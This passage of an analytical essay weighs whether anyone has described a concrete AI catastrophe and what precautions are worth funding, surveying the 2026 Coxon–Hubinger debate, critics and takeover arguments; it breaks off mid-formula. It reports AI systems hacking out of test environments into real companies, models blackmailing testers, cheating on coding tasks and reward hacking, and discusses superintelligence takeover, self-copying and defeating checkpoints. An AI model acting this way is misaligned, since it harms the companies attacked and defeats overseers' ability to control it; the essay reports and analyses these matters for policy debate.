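# Has anyone described a concrete AI catastrophe, and what should be spent on precautions if not?

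## What the claim says and how concrete a scenario can be

Some AI researchers think that future AI systems could kill a very large number of people, perhaps everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this worry at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A common reply is that nobody has spelled out, step by step, how the disaster would happen, and that it makes little sense to spend heavily on a danger nobody can describe.

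In September 2026 this exchange reached a mass audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted a thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also reported a qualification that got less attention. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, and he fears much more capable systems that arise once AI starts improving AI. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Coxon made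 the same distinction on CNN, where he said that current models might damage infrastructure but carry no risk of extinction.

Axios then asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and its editors complained in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon more or less conceded the point. He wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," which the Los Angeles Times quoted in *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

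People who called the thread vague were making two different complaints. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted evidence of negligence in the form of screenshots, emails and named decisions. The AI correspondent Ian Krietzberg told her that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company. Axios wanted to know the mechanism by which people would die. Coxon could have provided either one without the other, and the claim at issue here is about the mechanism.

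### A factual half and a practical half

The factual half of the claim is that no concrete scenario of large-scale danger from AI exists, which one good counterexample would refute. Coxon's trouble conveying such a scenario is weak evidence that none exists, because he was speaking for himself on social media and someone else may have described one elsewhere.

The practical half of the claim is that, because there is no concrete scenario, society should spend little or no money and effort on precautions. This conclusion also depends on the premise that people should prepare only for dangers they can describe in advance. A concrete scenario would not be enough to justify spending either, because describing it doesn't show that it is likely or that spending would make it less likely.

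So the two halves can come apart, and all four combinations have someone standing in or near them. (Few people state both halves outright, so some of the placements are approximate.)

- No concrete scenario, and policy should not run ahead of one. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz is the nearest fit. She accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and, in Forlini's account, warned that such generalities would produce "terrible policy". Her complaint was mostly about missing proof of negligence, but it is a complaint about acting on generalities.
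- No concrete scenario to hand, and strong action anyway. This is Coxon himself, who finds scenarios hard to convey and still thinks that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.
- A scenario, and strong action. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that within months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of machines under the control of malware. He also wants new law: Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, mentions a five-part plan of his for AI legislation.
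- Scenarios, and no great alarm. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW in Sydney, went through five of them in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* and ended by hoping that people would not be "too worried". He takes no position on budgets, so he belongs here by temperament more than by declared policy.

Some arguments bear on only one half of the claim. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, says that Anthropic's talk of risk serves a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning rules that would stifle smaller competitors. If he is right, that is a reason to distrust certain rules, even if Anthropic published a flawless scenario. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* is likewise about who gets to frame the debate, and it says that the probabilities are not the real issue. On the other side, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared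 Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Most passengers would get off without asking which sequence of mechanical failures he had in mind. But the comparison works only if Hubinger's estimate deserves as much trust as an aircraft engineer's, and that is very much in dispute.

### Catastrophe, extinction, existential catastrophe

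Much of the argument is confused because people use "doom" to mean several different outcomes. Here, a *catastrophe* means very many deaths or the lasting breakdown of essential systems such as power, water and food supply. *Extinction* is the death of every human. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future.

That last category can include outcomes in which nobody dies. Some researchers worry about what they call enfeeblement. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, describes this as people gradually handing control to machines until they can no longer define or even understand where they are going. A war that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

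The September statements did not all refer to the same one of these outcomes. Hubinger's figure was for the death of all humans. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and says "most people could die" if that happens. Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, and the death of most people is a catastrophe but not extinction.

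The same goes for *p(doom)*, a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, gives 10–20% for extinction. Amodei gives 25% for things going "really, really badly". These numbers don't show which man thinks extinction is more likely, because only Hinton's estimate is specifically about extinction. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such estimates are making "a wild guess".

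An engineered disease shows why the scale matters for the factual half. An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times summarises an outline by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. In it, people design new pathogens with some help from AI, create them in a laboratory, deliver them to chosen places, and infect large populations in several locations at once. The outline is thin, but it has actors, an order of events and a route to mass death. Anyone who accepts it as concrete can't also claim that no concrete scenario of *catastrophe* exists.

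This doesn't mean that anyone has described how the same weapon could kill *everybody*. Walsh argues in his CNA commentary that this would be remarkably hard, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, and very deadly ones tend to kill their hosts before the hosts can pass them on. Covid-19 killed under 1% of humanity. The Black Death killed more than a third of Europe's population, and Walsh expects that modern medicine and sanitation would keep the toll from plague well below that today. His rule is based on viruses that evolved, and it is unclear whether it would hold for one designed to break it. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, also thinks extinction is much harder to cause than people suppose. A reader can therefore reject the claim for catastrophe and still think it true, or at least unsettled, for extinction.

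### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

*Misuse* is harm that people direct an AI system to cause, as in the RAND outline. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Marks gives a recent small-scale case in which AI systems from several developers hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to. *Loss of control* is a further stage, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. Engineers who notice a misaligned system and switch it off have had a misalignment problem but have not lost control.

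*Superintelligence* means an AI system much more capable than the best humans in almost every field. People disagree about whether the word refers to anything coherent. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that the argument requires only that.

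### Six questions for a scenario

A *threat model* describes a type of danger and its causes in general terms. A journalist's claim that an autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown is a threat model, because it lists abilities without an order of events or an account of what the overseers do. A *scenario* is an ordered account of how a harm comes about, including the actors, the steps and the defences that fail.

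Scenarios can be more or less concrete, and six questions help to measure how concrete one is. The questions are easiest to understand when applied to a familiar danger, so the example here is an imaginary earth dam above a town.

1. *What system, with what abilities?* An earth embankment forty metres high, a full reservoir behind it, and a spillway (the channel that carries off surplus water) with a known capacity.
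2. *Why does it act, or who directs it?* Nobody directs it. A storm brings in more water than the spillway can let out. A saboteur with explosives would be a different answer and would call for different defences.
3. *What are the steps, in order?* The reservoir rises and water runs over the crest. The flow strips soil from the downstream face, a notch opens and deepens, and the reservoir empties through it into the valley.
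4. *Why does each defence fail?* The designers sized the spillway for a smaller storm. The operators opened the gates late, because opening them early would have flooded some farms. The power cut that came with the storm silenced the sirens.
5. *How does the harm reach the stated scale?* Fifty thousand people live in the valley, and the water reaches them in forty minutes, at night. The same breach above empty pasture would be an expensive accident.
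6. *What observation would count against the account?* A survey that finds the spillway large enough for the biggest storm that hydrologists think possible, or a drill in which the whole town gets out in twenty minutes.

An engineer who can answer all six questions has a concrete scenario, even if she can't say which storm will cause the disaster or in which decade. So it would be unfair to demand a date or an exact prediction from people who worry about AI, but we can fairly ask them the fourth and fifth questions, which general warnings usually don't answer.

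Coxon's thread does poorly on this test. He writes of systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which partly describes their abilities, but he doesn't give the order of events, the defences that fail or how everyone dies. Bostrom's old thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips does better on motive, since the machine has a badly specified goal and no regard for people. Walsh's objection to it concerns defences, since paperclip factories need planning permission and would face lawsuits, protests and activists in front of the bulldozers. Amodei's botnet scenario includes a system, a method and a stated harm of billions of dollars of damage. Some experts told the Associated Press that the internet is too fragmented for anything to take over all of it, which is also an objection about defences. Billions of dollars of damage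 is also not a catastrophe in the sense used here unless power, water or transport stay down long enough for many people to die.

The dam is an easier case than AI in two ways. First, surveyors can measure the dam, whereas the AI system in most extinction scenarios does not exist yet, so any description of its abilities is a forecast. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a related point, insisting that Hubinger's "AI" refers to one specific type of system, not AI in general. Second, a capable adversary responds to its operators, unlike a dam, which is why some people who fear superintelligence say that nobody could list its moves beforehand. Walsh calls this a catch-22 and likens it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. He ranks the superintelligence scenario last for both precision and probability. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether saying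 that nobody could list the moves is an evasion or describes a real feature of the danger.

### Investment and restriction

"Precaution" covers two kinds of action taken before anyone has established that an activity is dangerous, and they burden different people to different degrees. *Precautionary investment* is spending money and effort on research, monitoring and readiness, for example by studying why models misbehave. *Precautionary restriction* is limiting or halting the activity, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and the temporary ban that Coxon floated.

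Some measures lie in between. *Watchfulness* is systematic monitoring for warning signs, with some ability to respond when they appear. Bills in Congress that would make AI companies report serious safety incidents are an example. A *threshold commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event is observed. It imposes little burden at first but may impose a large one later. The bill from Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu is a mixture, since it would require developers to put "kill switches" in powerful models but leave them free to keep building.

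The lack of a concrete scenario is a much stronger argument against restricting AI than against investing in precautions. If the danger turns out to be unreal, a government that funded research and monitoring will have lost the money, though it may have gained some useful computer security. A ban would have deprived people of whatever benefits the technology would have brought, including many who never agreed to take that risk. Forlini's complaint that Coxon named no project that could be shut down is a strong objection to a shutdown, because an official has to know what to shut down. It is a much weaker objection to a research budget, since part of the researchers' job would be to find out whether a scenario is coherent.

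## The case for waiting until someone gives a testable scenario

People who want to delay precautions until someone describes the danger properly tend to mix together four common arguments, and a good reply to one may not answer another. The arguments concern who has the burden of proof, whether anyone can test the warnings, what the warnings crowd out, and who profits from them.

### Burden of proof

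In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the field's best-known researchers signed it. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained that the signatories had given no tangible scenario. Within a week Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, told the news agency AFP that he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

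The argument behind these remarks is that people who want public money must say what harm it would prevent, because the money has other uses. People who warn of extinction have not said how it would happen, so, on this view, nobody can tell what the money would prevent, and governments owe them nothing until they explain. Officials routinely reason this way. A health ministry that gets a request for a vaccine budget will ask which disease the vaccine is for.

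Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, described the evidence he wants in a CNN wire story that Scripps News carried in September 2026. He doesn't mind people appealing to an unfathomable superintelligence in conversation, but for legislation he wants a "chain of physical evidence, measurable consequences and measurable evidence that have grounding". He expects scenarios to fall short of that standard. He compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one piece out of order ruins the whole model. He also said that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but we rarely see the weapons because laws and police control the supply chains. So a scenario in which an AI system makes a weapon has to explain how the system gets past controls that work today, which is the fourth of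 the six questions from the dam example.

Marcus still holds a version of his 2023 view, but it has become more specific. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026), Marcus grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would need some way to kill every last person. He says he has never seen anyone from the worried camp handle that step with sophistication. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the actual extinction weak and unconvincing. He now objects that the best extinction scenario he knows of is bad, rather than that no scenario exists, and this is harder to refute by pointing to a book.

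(He is not dismissive of Coxon, either. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but offers a "disconcerting (and plausible)" view of the thinking inside two leading labs. The site took this to mean that the extinction warning itself was not implausible. Marcus's own words are narrower than that, since what he called plausible was Coxon's picture of how people at the labs think.)

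The best reply to the burden-of-proof argument is that it works much better against a ban than against a research budget, as does Forlini's complaint about Coxon. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, supports research despite his doubts. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is no expert and had always worried more about climate change. He joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, would like many people to think seriously about the risk.

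Gowers also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. I doubt this will persuade any sceptic, because the 0.1% is an assumption, and almost any project looks good if you assume a small effect and multiply it by the world's population. His other reason, that people should look into a danger this serious, doesn't depend on that figure.

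Sceptics can fairly reply that research into AI risk has been under way for a while. Marcus guesses that the people he calls doomers have attracted close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, and says that none of the safety work they sponsored has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. The lack of a solution isn't evidence that the problem is imaginary, but research budgets also have to be justified by their results, and "we are still finding out" becomes a weaker reason for funding each year that nobody reports any findings.

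### Falsifiability

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the warnings. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told CNN. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false.

Khlaaf also showed what a checkable claim looks like. To the fear that an AI system will take over nuclear weapons, she responds that nuclear facilities are air-gapped, or cut off from the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to go in on a USB drive. The air gap is a real obstacle, though not a complete one, since Stuxnet did get in. Soares's response, in the same Scripps News piece, was that he worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and make its own nuclear weapons, or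 something more advanced, not about one that takes ours. This understandably frustrates people like Khlaaf, because she raises engineering obstacles to one route and is told that the danger lies on another that nobody has specified.

The long version of the complaint comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three of them co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their target is Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In outline:

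1. A theory about future AI is credible only if it has evidence behind it, and to have evidence it must make predictions that people can test on the systems of today.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that present training methods produce AI systems with alien preferences, which will kill everyone as a side effect once they are strong enough. It makes no such predictions, or only ones loose enough to fit whatever happens.
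3. So the theory is a poor guide to public policy.

Barnett and colleagues want to see the predicted failure in existing models. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case in an online appendix, including a model that blackmailed people in tests, another that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, and rare ones, so they count against "alien" drives. They compare the idea that friendly models may be hiding their real aims to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. It is possible, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

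Barnett and colleagues also argue that waiting should be safe. Engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing versions, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. In their view, AI companies did the same between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and the models became far more controllable along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working, because the first system strong enough to kill everyone has to be safe on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between systems that are that strong and systems that aren't. Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. They also reject Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient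 descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they expect AI systems to match what developers train for much more closely.

Replying to a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that a claim about a future system can rest on logic, and that the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. The commenter added that when researchers do produce the behaviour in present models, critics dismiss it as a toy example. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called S.K. wrote that no existing model could survive without people or win a fight against them, so a model has nothing to gain by trying, and we can learn little from the absence of plots. S.K. was also not reassured by the idea that AI systems have human drives, since people with ordinary drives have committed genocide.

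I think the commenters are right that good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one. But by the same reasoning, a chatbot that blackmails someone in a test is also poor evidence about a future superintelligence, which makes Yudkowsky and Soares's six cases much less convincing.

Taken literally, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is falsifiable, because it would be disproved if someone built the AI and people survived. But nobody should want to run that test, and before it happens the pessimists and Barnett and colleagues can agree on nearly every observation. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated fixing works on an AI system that can outwit the people doing the fixing, either. The unfalsifiability objection is therefore a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but a much weaker reason to be confident that we can fix problems as they arise.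 The track record of other technologies favours fixing problems as they arise, if AI is similar enough to them.

The essay's evidence is also dated. It was published in November 2025 and says that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which is still true as far as anyone knows. But the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in summer 2026 to solve a problem. This fits the kind of risk that Barnett and colleagues accept as plausible, a worse form of something that present systems already do. It also makes it harder to say that people worried about AI catastrophe can't point to anything observable.

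### Displacement

A third argument is that the danger might be real, but talking about it does harm now. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers have limited time, and the public can attend to only a few things at once. Surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs are documented harms, while extinction by a rogue superintelligence is hypothetical and, in their view, very unlikely. They conclude that making extinction a global priority takes effort away from where it would do more good. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which we know can happen but spend relatively little on because it is improbable.

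They offer one example in which the two aims directly conflict. If the fear is of an AI system loose on the internet, it makes sense to limit the open release of models and training data. But the same limits could hinder efforts to make AI companies more transparent or to prevent monopolies. This example is more persuasive than the general point about attention because a regulator would have to choose between the two aims.

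In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect that scrutiny of the people giving the warnings is also being crowded out, including the question of why a skilled model-builder should be an authority on the fate of humanity. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of over 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only response was "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames a long habit of treating the makers of a technology as the best judges of what it will do to society. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has lamented how the news constructs expertise about AI.

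*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) formalizes and assesses the displacement argument. In this reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects: it drives hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, it lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and it draws legislators' attention to future systems. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

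Swoboda and colleagues found that the claims that talk of extinction distracts from present harms are largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs exist. Investment in generative AI rose sharply, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023 by the figures they cite, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. Legislators continued to address present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one that focused on catastrophic risk. Search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on it kept their funding.

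I would put moderate weight on this study. Its evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, well before extinction reached the evening news, and one author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Attention to present harms may also have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without concern about extinction, and a rise in searches can't settle that. The study does establish that people who assert as fact that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms have not shown it either.

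Richards and colleagues also think delay carries little risk because they expect to see the danger coming. AI systems depend on people for power, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence could not safely get rid of us until machines ran the entire economy, from mines to chip factories. People can intervene at each step towards that. If they are right, nobody has to pay for a defence against rogue superintelligence today.

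Swoboda and colleagues also examined the checkpoint argument and were more critical of it. They argue that a superintelligence could manipulate people, make money and copy itself widely before anyone tried to shut it down, so checkpoints after it exists would be of little use. Earlier checkpoints are more promising, but people would have to recognise which system was dangerous and then agree not to build it. They note that no leading lab joined the pause proposed in 2023. One could object that the labs had no good reason to pause then, because the models of 2023 were not dangerous. Still, checkpoints work only if someone has the authority to stop development, and setting that up requires some spending in advance.

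### Interest

The fourth argument is that we should discount warnings of catastrophe from people who sell AI, because the sellers benefit from them. Investors and customers will pay more for a technology they believe is immensely powerful, and a warning that it could end the world implies that it is. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade makes a version of this argument. Marcus makes another, writing that each time the doomers say AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists put in billions more.

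It matters whether this claim is about motives or effects. Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more fear in private than in the press. His former colleague Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Senior employees also tend to own more of the company, which is a reason for suspicion. But the critics don't rely on bad faith. Marcus thinks that at least some people at the companies believe what they say, and Ball thinks the industry has spread its myth so successfully that it has come to believe it. Their claim is therefore about the effects of the warnings, and a warning can be true even if it attracts investors.

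Talk of extinction would be a strange choice if it were only advertising, because it frightens legislators as well as exciting investors. The Los Angeles Times reported that policymakers "from Washington to Sacramento" were racing to impose new guardrails in the week of Coxon's thread. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the danger.

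This answers the crude version of the argument fairly well, but it works less well against Sacks's version, in which the companies welcome rules as long as they help to write them. TechCentral.ie quotes a Reuters report that the biggest AI companies want less regulation around the world "or to shape the rules as they are written". It also points out that companies asking governments to take more responsibility are often pushing for a huge expansion of data centres, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had recently attended a meeting at which the US government urged other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI. The companies' record of supporting binding rules that would cost them money or slow them down is a better test than their statements, and that record is mixed.

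Even if this argument were entirely right, it would discredit only some of the people giving warnings. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, and many of the academics who signed the 2023 statement have no AI company to promote. People on the other side have interests too. Barnett and colleagues have a company whose work, they say, critics accuse of destroying the world, and one of the four people who wrote the Noema essay is a vice president at Google. Their arguments still deserve an answer, as do those of people at Anthropic.

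### What people disagree about in public

All four arguments are about how to treat the warnings. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some data on how much of the public debate is like this and how much is a direct dispute over what AI will do. The study covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show popular with people in technology, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted what each guest concluded about AI risk and the premises behind it, including ones the guest left unstated. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning.

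This gave 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then paired every pessimistic chain with every optimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and looked for the points where the two clashed. Of 9,182 pairs, 82% reached conclusions that no one person could hold together. They sorted the underlying clashes in these pairs by type:

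| Type of clash | Share of underlying clashes | Share expected from how often such premises occur |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

So the two sides mostly accept the same present facts, and both think extinction would be terrible. They differ over causes and forecasts. The optimists' main replies were that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 chains, from 10 speakers) and that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it (6 chains). The main pessimistic story was a misaligned superintelligence with goals that have no place for humans (14 chains, from 12 speakers). All three are claims about AI rather than demands like Cristianini's.

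This doesn't show that the four arguments are rare. The researchers grouped chains by causal mechanism, and a complaint about the burden of proof has none. Guests on one podcast aren't a sample of the public either. But when Koçak and colleagues compared the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, most of the dispute was about whether abilities will grow gradually enough for safety work to keep up. Yudkowsky disagrees with Barnett and colleagues about the same thing. A scenario with dated steps would be useful because each side would have to say at which step it expects the story to go wrong.

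### What the critics would pay for

Critics who reject the extinction warnings differ on how much to spend on precautions. Barnett and colleagues come nearest to wanting no special spending. They trust developers to find and fix problems in the normal course of business, and the kinds of problem they consider worth worrying about are flattery of users and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it). Their essay doesn't propose any public spending, but it doesn't argue against all safety work either. Xing's position is close to theirs because he thinks existing controls on dangerous materials are doing a fantastic job, though those controls are themselves a precaution that needs continued funding.

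Most of the others would still spend money, but on something else. Marcus said in the 2023 interview, which Taipei Times (2023) also carried, that his larger worry was that people are building AI systems "that we don't have very good control over". By 2026 he was also worried about the concentration of power in a few AI companies. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told CNN that AI may amplify the risk of nuclear war but that the material danger still lies in the weapons, which suggests spending on precautions against the weapons themselves. Richards and colleagues want more spent on present harms but say outright that research on existential risk from AI should continue. They deny only that this risk ranks with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

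Some people go further and say that spending on ordinary failures would also prevent the extreme ones, because every AI disaster would require human carelessness or malice at some point. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They agree that such spending would prevent a lot of harm, but they see no reason why society can't work on both. They also suspect that nobody can tell which kinds of carelessness are dangerous without studying the extreme cases. If they are right about that, even a critic who wants to spend only on present harms has a reason to pay a few people to write scenarios.

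## The case that a detailed scenario is not needed

People who fear superintelligence argue that someone facing a far more capable opponent can know he will lose without knowing how. If they are right, a missing scenario is poor evidence that we are safe, and waiting for one would be a mistake.

### Losing to a better player

A beginner playing the world chess champion can be nearly certain that he will lose, even though he can't name the moves that will beat him. If he could name them, he would be about as good as the champion. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way in their book, where they distinguish predicting how something will end from predicting the path it will take. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They think the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is just as easy to predict,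 and they offer their own story of the conflict only as an illustration. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky compared humanity to a ten-year-old playing Stockfish 15, a chess program far stronger than any human player.

The argument has three steps:

1. A superintelligence would be much better than people at the things that decide conflicts, such as planning, persuasion and inventing tools.
2. When one side is much better at those things, it usually wins, often by means that the other side did not foresee.
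3. So if a superintelligence wanted something incompatible with our survival, we would probably lose, and we should expect to be unable to say how.

In chess, people have measured how often the better player wins. The Elo system rates players from their past results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

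In chess, a rating lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A beginner's confidence that he will lose to a champion therefore rests on a huge number of earlier games, and he needs no theory of how champions think. Nobody can calculate such a rating for humanity against a superintelligence, because the two have never competed. The chess example shows that a person can reasonably predict a defeat without predicting the moves, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in our case.

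Chess also differs from the world in ways that don't all favour the same side.

- **The rules are fixed, and both players know them.** Outside chess, a more capable opponent may use moves that the weaker side didn't know were possible, which makes the weaker side's position worse. But people can also do things that the beginner can't, such as cutting off the power or refusing to build the opponent in the first place.
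- **The goal is known.** The beginner knows before the first move that the champion wants to checkmate him. What a future AI system would want is a large part of what people are arguing about.
- **The two sides start with equal pieces.** A champion with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however well he plays.
- **Chess needs no physical experiments.** DeepMind's program AlphaZero overtook the best existing chess engine within hours by playing millions of games against itself. It could do this because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. Nobody can simulate a new virus in a human body anything like as well.

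### Is the argument circular?

In the French version of his September 2026 essay, in the magazine We Demain, Walsh calls the appeal to unforeseeable means a rather annoying piece of circular reasoning. When people worried about AI catastrophe are asked how a superintelligence would kill us, he says, they answer that only a superintelligence could know.

He is right about some uses of the argument. People whose only reason for thinking that an AI system could defeat humanity is that we can't imagine its methods have assumed the superior ability they needed to prove. The beginner's reasoning isn't circular, because he has separate evidence that the champion is better and infers from it that the champion will make moves he can't foresee. People who worry about AI can reason in the same order, but they also need separate evidence. Tests of how well AI systems hack, persuade and plan would be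 evidence, though they would not settle how a conflict with all of humanity would go.

Walsh also criticises the paperclip story for treating intelligence as if it were power. A very intelligent system may lack the means to carry out its plans, like the champion with a lone king. The usual reply is that a capable system could start with very little and acquire what it needs by earning money or persuading people to help. That is a claim about particular steps and defences, so anyone who makes it is again describing a scenario, at least in part.

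### Pinker and Alexander

One of Pinker's objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) is that people worried about AI catastrophe treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through people up to an all-knowing machine. He adds that any intelligent system is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation". On 20 September 2026 Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and wrote the letter instead.

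Alexander answered with his own open letter, much of which defends the idea that one mind can have more intelligence than another. He cites studies finding that animals that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, as people do, and research finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He accepts that current systems are uneven, but expects that if they keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the skills where the systems are weakest. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

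(Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, had put a less flattering explanation to Pinker. Perhaps the long fight over *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests, has primed people to see intelligence as one scale that runs across species and on to machines.)

Alexander's best evidence is Pinker's own record. In 2022 Pinker and Marcus doubted that larger language models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and GPT-4 then did that sum easily. According to IT之家's Chinese summary of the letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable these models would become. That is a good reason to distrust any claim that AI will stop improving just short of human ability.

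This argument is a weaker answer to the point about experiments, because a system could be far more intelligent than any biologist and still have to wait three weeks for a culture to grow.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned this point into a model. Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that gain abilities by testing hypotheses, many of them useless. An agent with intelligence β, a number from 0 to 1, picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that a given pick is productive is

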